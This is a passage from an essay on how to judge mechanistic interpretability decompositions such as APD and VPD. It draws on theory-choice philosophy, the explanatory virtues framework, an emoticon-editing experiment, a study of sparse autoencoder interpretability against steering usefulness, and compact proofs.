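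A training loss appears to use Sen's solution, since it adds up scores on the different criteria. In the example, the loss could be the error plus $a$ times the number of active parts plus $b$ times the average rank.

| Weights | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.0005,\ b=0.05$ | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| $a=0.002,\ b=0.1$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B |
| $a=0.001,\ b=0.2$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | C |

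Every row gives a clear ranking, so the theorem does not apply to the loss. But $a$ and $b$ set the common scale, and the three columns don't determine how much error should count the same as one active part. A weighted loss therefore assumes that the scores are comparable and leaves the researcher to choose the weights. This is Kuhn's version of the problem, in which many rules are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose one.

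Some theories do supply a rate of exchange. Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, in which a hypothesis $H$ has a prior probability $P(H)$ and gives the evidence $e$ a probability $P(e\,|\,H)$. The rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the larger product, or equivalently the larger sum

$$\log_2 P(H)+\log_2 P(e\,|\,H).$$

Both terms are in bits, and probability theory gives them equal weight. The negative of their sum is the length of a two-part code, so the principle of minimum description length has the same advantage. The researcher still has to choose the prior, which amounts to choosing which hypotheses get short codewords, so the result still depends on the choice of vocabulary. APD and VPD lack even the common unit, because neither measures the error in the network's weights in bits.

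Philosophers still disagree about whether voting is a good model for choosing theories. A voter can change how they rank the same options, but a criterion such as simplicity always ranks the same theories the same way, so one can argue that a rule for combining criteria needn't handle every possible ranking. This argument is weaker for a loss function, which researchers expect to work on networks they haven't trained yet. Okasha has replied to two of his critics, and *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) returns to the question.

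### Virtues of a good explanation

Criteria could still be more than preferences if they tend to lead people to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, build a framework for interpretability research on this idea. They cite two groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that without agreed standards, researchers in this position must either suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference.

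"Evaluating Explanations: An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability" distinguishes explanatory *values*, which are whatever scientists happen to prize, from explanatory *virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Its list of virtues draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Accuracy and precision come from the Bayesians, for example, and simplicity and fruitfulness come from Kuhn. The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, and the fourth tradition favors explanations that appeal to general laws.

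Simplicity is among the virtues they consider most important, but they describe three ways to measure it and warn that different measures may rank explanations differently:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is the length of the explanation in bits, given a background theory.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

VPD's count of active subcomponents measures parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that under such a measure, a very simple object and a very complex one can count the same. Minimality alone would therefore leave a network whole, as a single component. APD's formula is closer to conciseness, whose definition includes a background theory, so two researchers with different background theories can measure different lengths. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to define simplicity for interpretability is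 an open question, and they name APD among the early attempts to treat explanation as compression.

The requirement that an explanation be hard to vary is meant to exclude details that do no work. If someone can alter an explanation slightly and it fits the data equally well, the altered detail was arbitrary. In the formal version, a good explanation $E$ is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E),$$

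where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observed data and $k$ is a measure of complexity. A local maximum means that no small edit to the explanation gives a higher value.

In the first section's example of thin data, where every input to the identity matrix lay on the first axis, the two parts could contain an arbitrary number $c$ that cancelled in their sum. Changing $c$ from 5 to 6 does not reduce accuracy, which suggests that $c$ describes nothing in the data. Whether the formula reflects this depends on how $k$ is defined. If $k$ is the rank of the parts, $hv$ is the same for every $c$, so every value is at a flat maximum. If $k$ is the number of digits needed to write the parts down, $c=0$ scores best.

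If $k$ is in bits and the logarithm is base 2, $hv(E)$ is again the negative of a two-part code length, so it raises the same question of which code to use. It also compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, so two very different decompositions can both be hard to vary.

The framework can't settle the dispute about realism either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that an explanation refer to real entities within the model before its virtues are compared, but a conventionalist doubts that this condition picks out one set of parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the link between virtues and truth by pointing to work on the history and philosophy of science, but the theories studied there have had centuries to succeed or fail, while parameter decomposition has a record of less than two years.

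### Success that the criteria did not train for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as how well an explanation fits data that weren't available when someone devised it. They count usefulness for a practical task as an important kind of fruitfulness. This suggests testing whether the parts of a decomposition help with something that its training didn't reward.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by editing their language model, aiming to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting the letter "o" after an opening character such as a colon. Always predicting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary sentences, so the edit has to act only where an emoticon is beginning.

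They found six subcomponents, all in the matrix that leads out of the third layer's neurons, that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. They chose one of them, $uv^\top$, kept its reading direction $v$ and replaced its writing direction $u$. If $\hat u_o$ is the direction (scaled to length 1) that raises the model's prediction of "o", and $s$ is the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

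$$W'=W-(u+s\,\hat u_o)\,v^\top .$$

This replaces the old subcomponent with $-s\,\hat u_o v^\top$. The dot product with $v$ is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes "o" more likely.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to the weights. They trained one set of LoRA edits on 10 examples and another on 947, where each example contained the opening character and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after that character and penalised changes to the model's other predictions. They compared how often each edited model predicted "o" with how much its other predictions changed, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the whole dataset.

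With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse across the dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents, and say their editing technique was the first interpretable one they tried. They see some promise where labelled examples are hard to obtain or where people need to understand an edit.

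VPD's training never rewarded changing what a subcomponent writes, so the result is evidence that this subcomponent was useful in a way it wasn't trained for. It is weaker evidence about the decomposition as a whole, because the edit relied on a single direction $v$ that detects emoticons in context. Any other method that found such a direction could have supported the same edit, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try it with a rival decomposition.

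The measure also wasn't fully independent of the decomposition, because the subcomponent's own causal importance determined which tokens counted as openings of emoticons, both in the LoRA training examples and in the tests. If the subcomponent missed some emoticons, a model that correctly put "o" there would get no credit, and the comparison across the dataset would count the change as a side effect. A list of emoticons compiled by people who hadn't seen the decomposition would remove this problem.

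Another check is to ablate parts of the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". They found a graph of the 14 subcomponents needed to make the right prediction when everything else is removed. That graph fails completely under adversarial masks, so it isn't mechanistically faithful, and the graph that withstands them is much larger. But two subcomponents in the small graph seemed especially important. Removing both from the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead.

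A drop in probability isn't very surprising, because it is close to what VPD trains its importances to predict. The shift to other closing symbols is more informative, because it suggests that the two subcomponents help select the *kind* of bracket. An account that fails one of the criteria was good enough to find these subcomponents. A pragmatist can accept that, but it means that practical success doesn't confirm all the criteria together.

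### Readable parts and useful parts

People often treat readability as a sign that parts will be useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 sparse autoencoders, which they trained on three language models using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe each dictionary entry and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the entry. They measured usefulness by adding an entry's direction to the activations of the model under study while it generated text, which should push the text towards the entry's topic. A language model then judged whether the text expressed the topic, followed the instructions and read fluently.

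Across all pairs of autoencoders, the rank correlation between the interpretability and usefulness scores was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair was also the more useful one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and there was none in those with several hundred active entries.

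Wang and colleagues then selected the entries that most affected the model's confidence in its next word, which improved steering considerably. The correlation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering was −0.069, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective entries. But percentage improvement depends on the starting point, and autoencoders that steered badly at first had more room to improve, so the correlation doesn't show that the more interpretable autoencoders ended up no more useful than the others.

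The study compares only sparse autoencoders, so it can't show how well readable parameter components would perform. It is still a reason not to judge VPD against its rivals by intruder detection alone. Its measure of usefulness also reflects people's choices, since the three qualities come from an existing benchmark and the scores depend on a language model's judgement. Different autoencoders might do better on another task, such as finding the cause of an error.

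### Proofs as an outside yardstick

Compact proofs, a method introduced by Gross and colleagues in 2024, depend much less on anyone's judgement. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a researcher turns an explanation of a model into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A good explanation makes this guarantee tight (close to the true accuracy) and quick to calculate. Running the model on every possible input always gives a tight guarantee, but it takes the most computation. A good explanation reduces that computation by showing which calculations are unnecessary.

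A network might compute 100 separate functions, each of an input that can take 10 values. Checking every combination would take $10^{100}$ runs. If an explanation shows that the functions hardly affect one another, a proof can check each function separately, in 1,000 runs total, and then add a limit on how much the others can interfere. If the explanation is wrong and the functions interfere, the limit has to be so loose that the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees and shorter proofs.

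This test bears directly on mechanistic faithfulness, because a proof sets a limit that no case can exceed, which an adversarial search cannot do. The test would be hard for VPD's current decomposition to pass. If the proof had to hold for unneeded subcomponents at any strength between absent and fully present, it would have to cover the masks that drove the KL divergence to 40.2, and the guarantee would be useless. The guarantee might be more useful if the proof covered only the contributions those subcomponents can actually make.

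The researcher still has to choose which measure of performance to guarantee and on which inputs. A tighter guarantee usually takes more computation, so two explanations can each be better in one respect. But whether a guarantee holds is a mathematical question, and nobody can improve it by adjusting the loss that produced the decomposition. Model size is a greater obstacle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds noise and researchers have no known mechanisms to check against.
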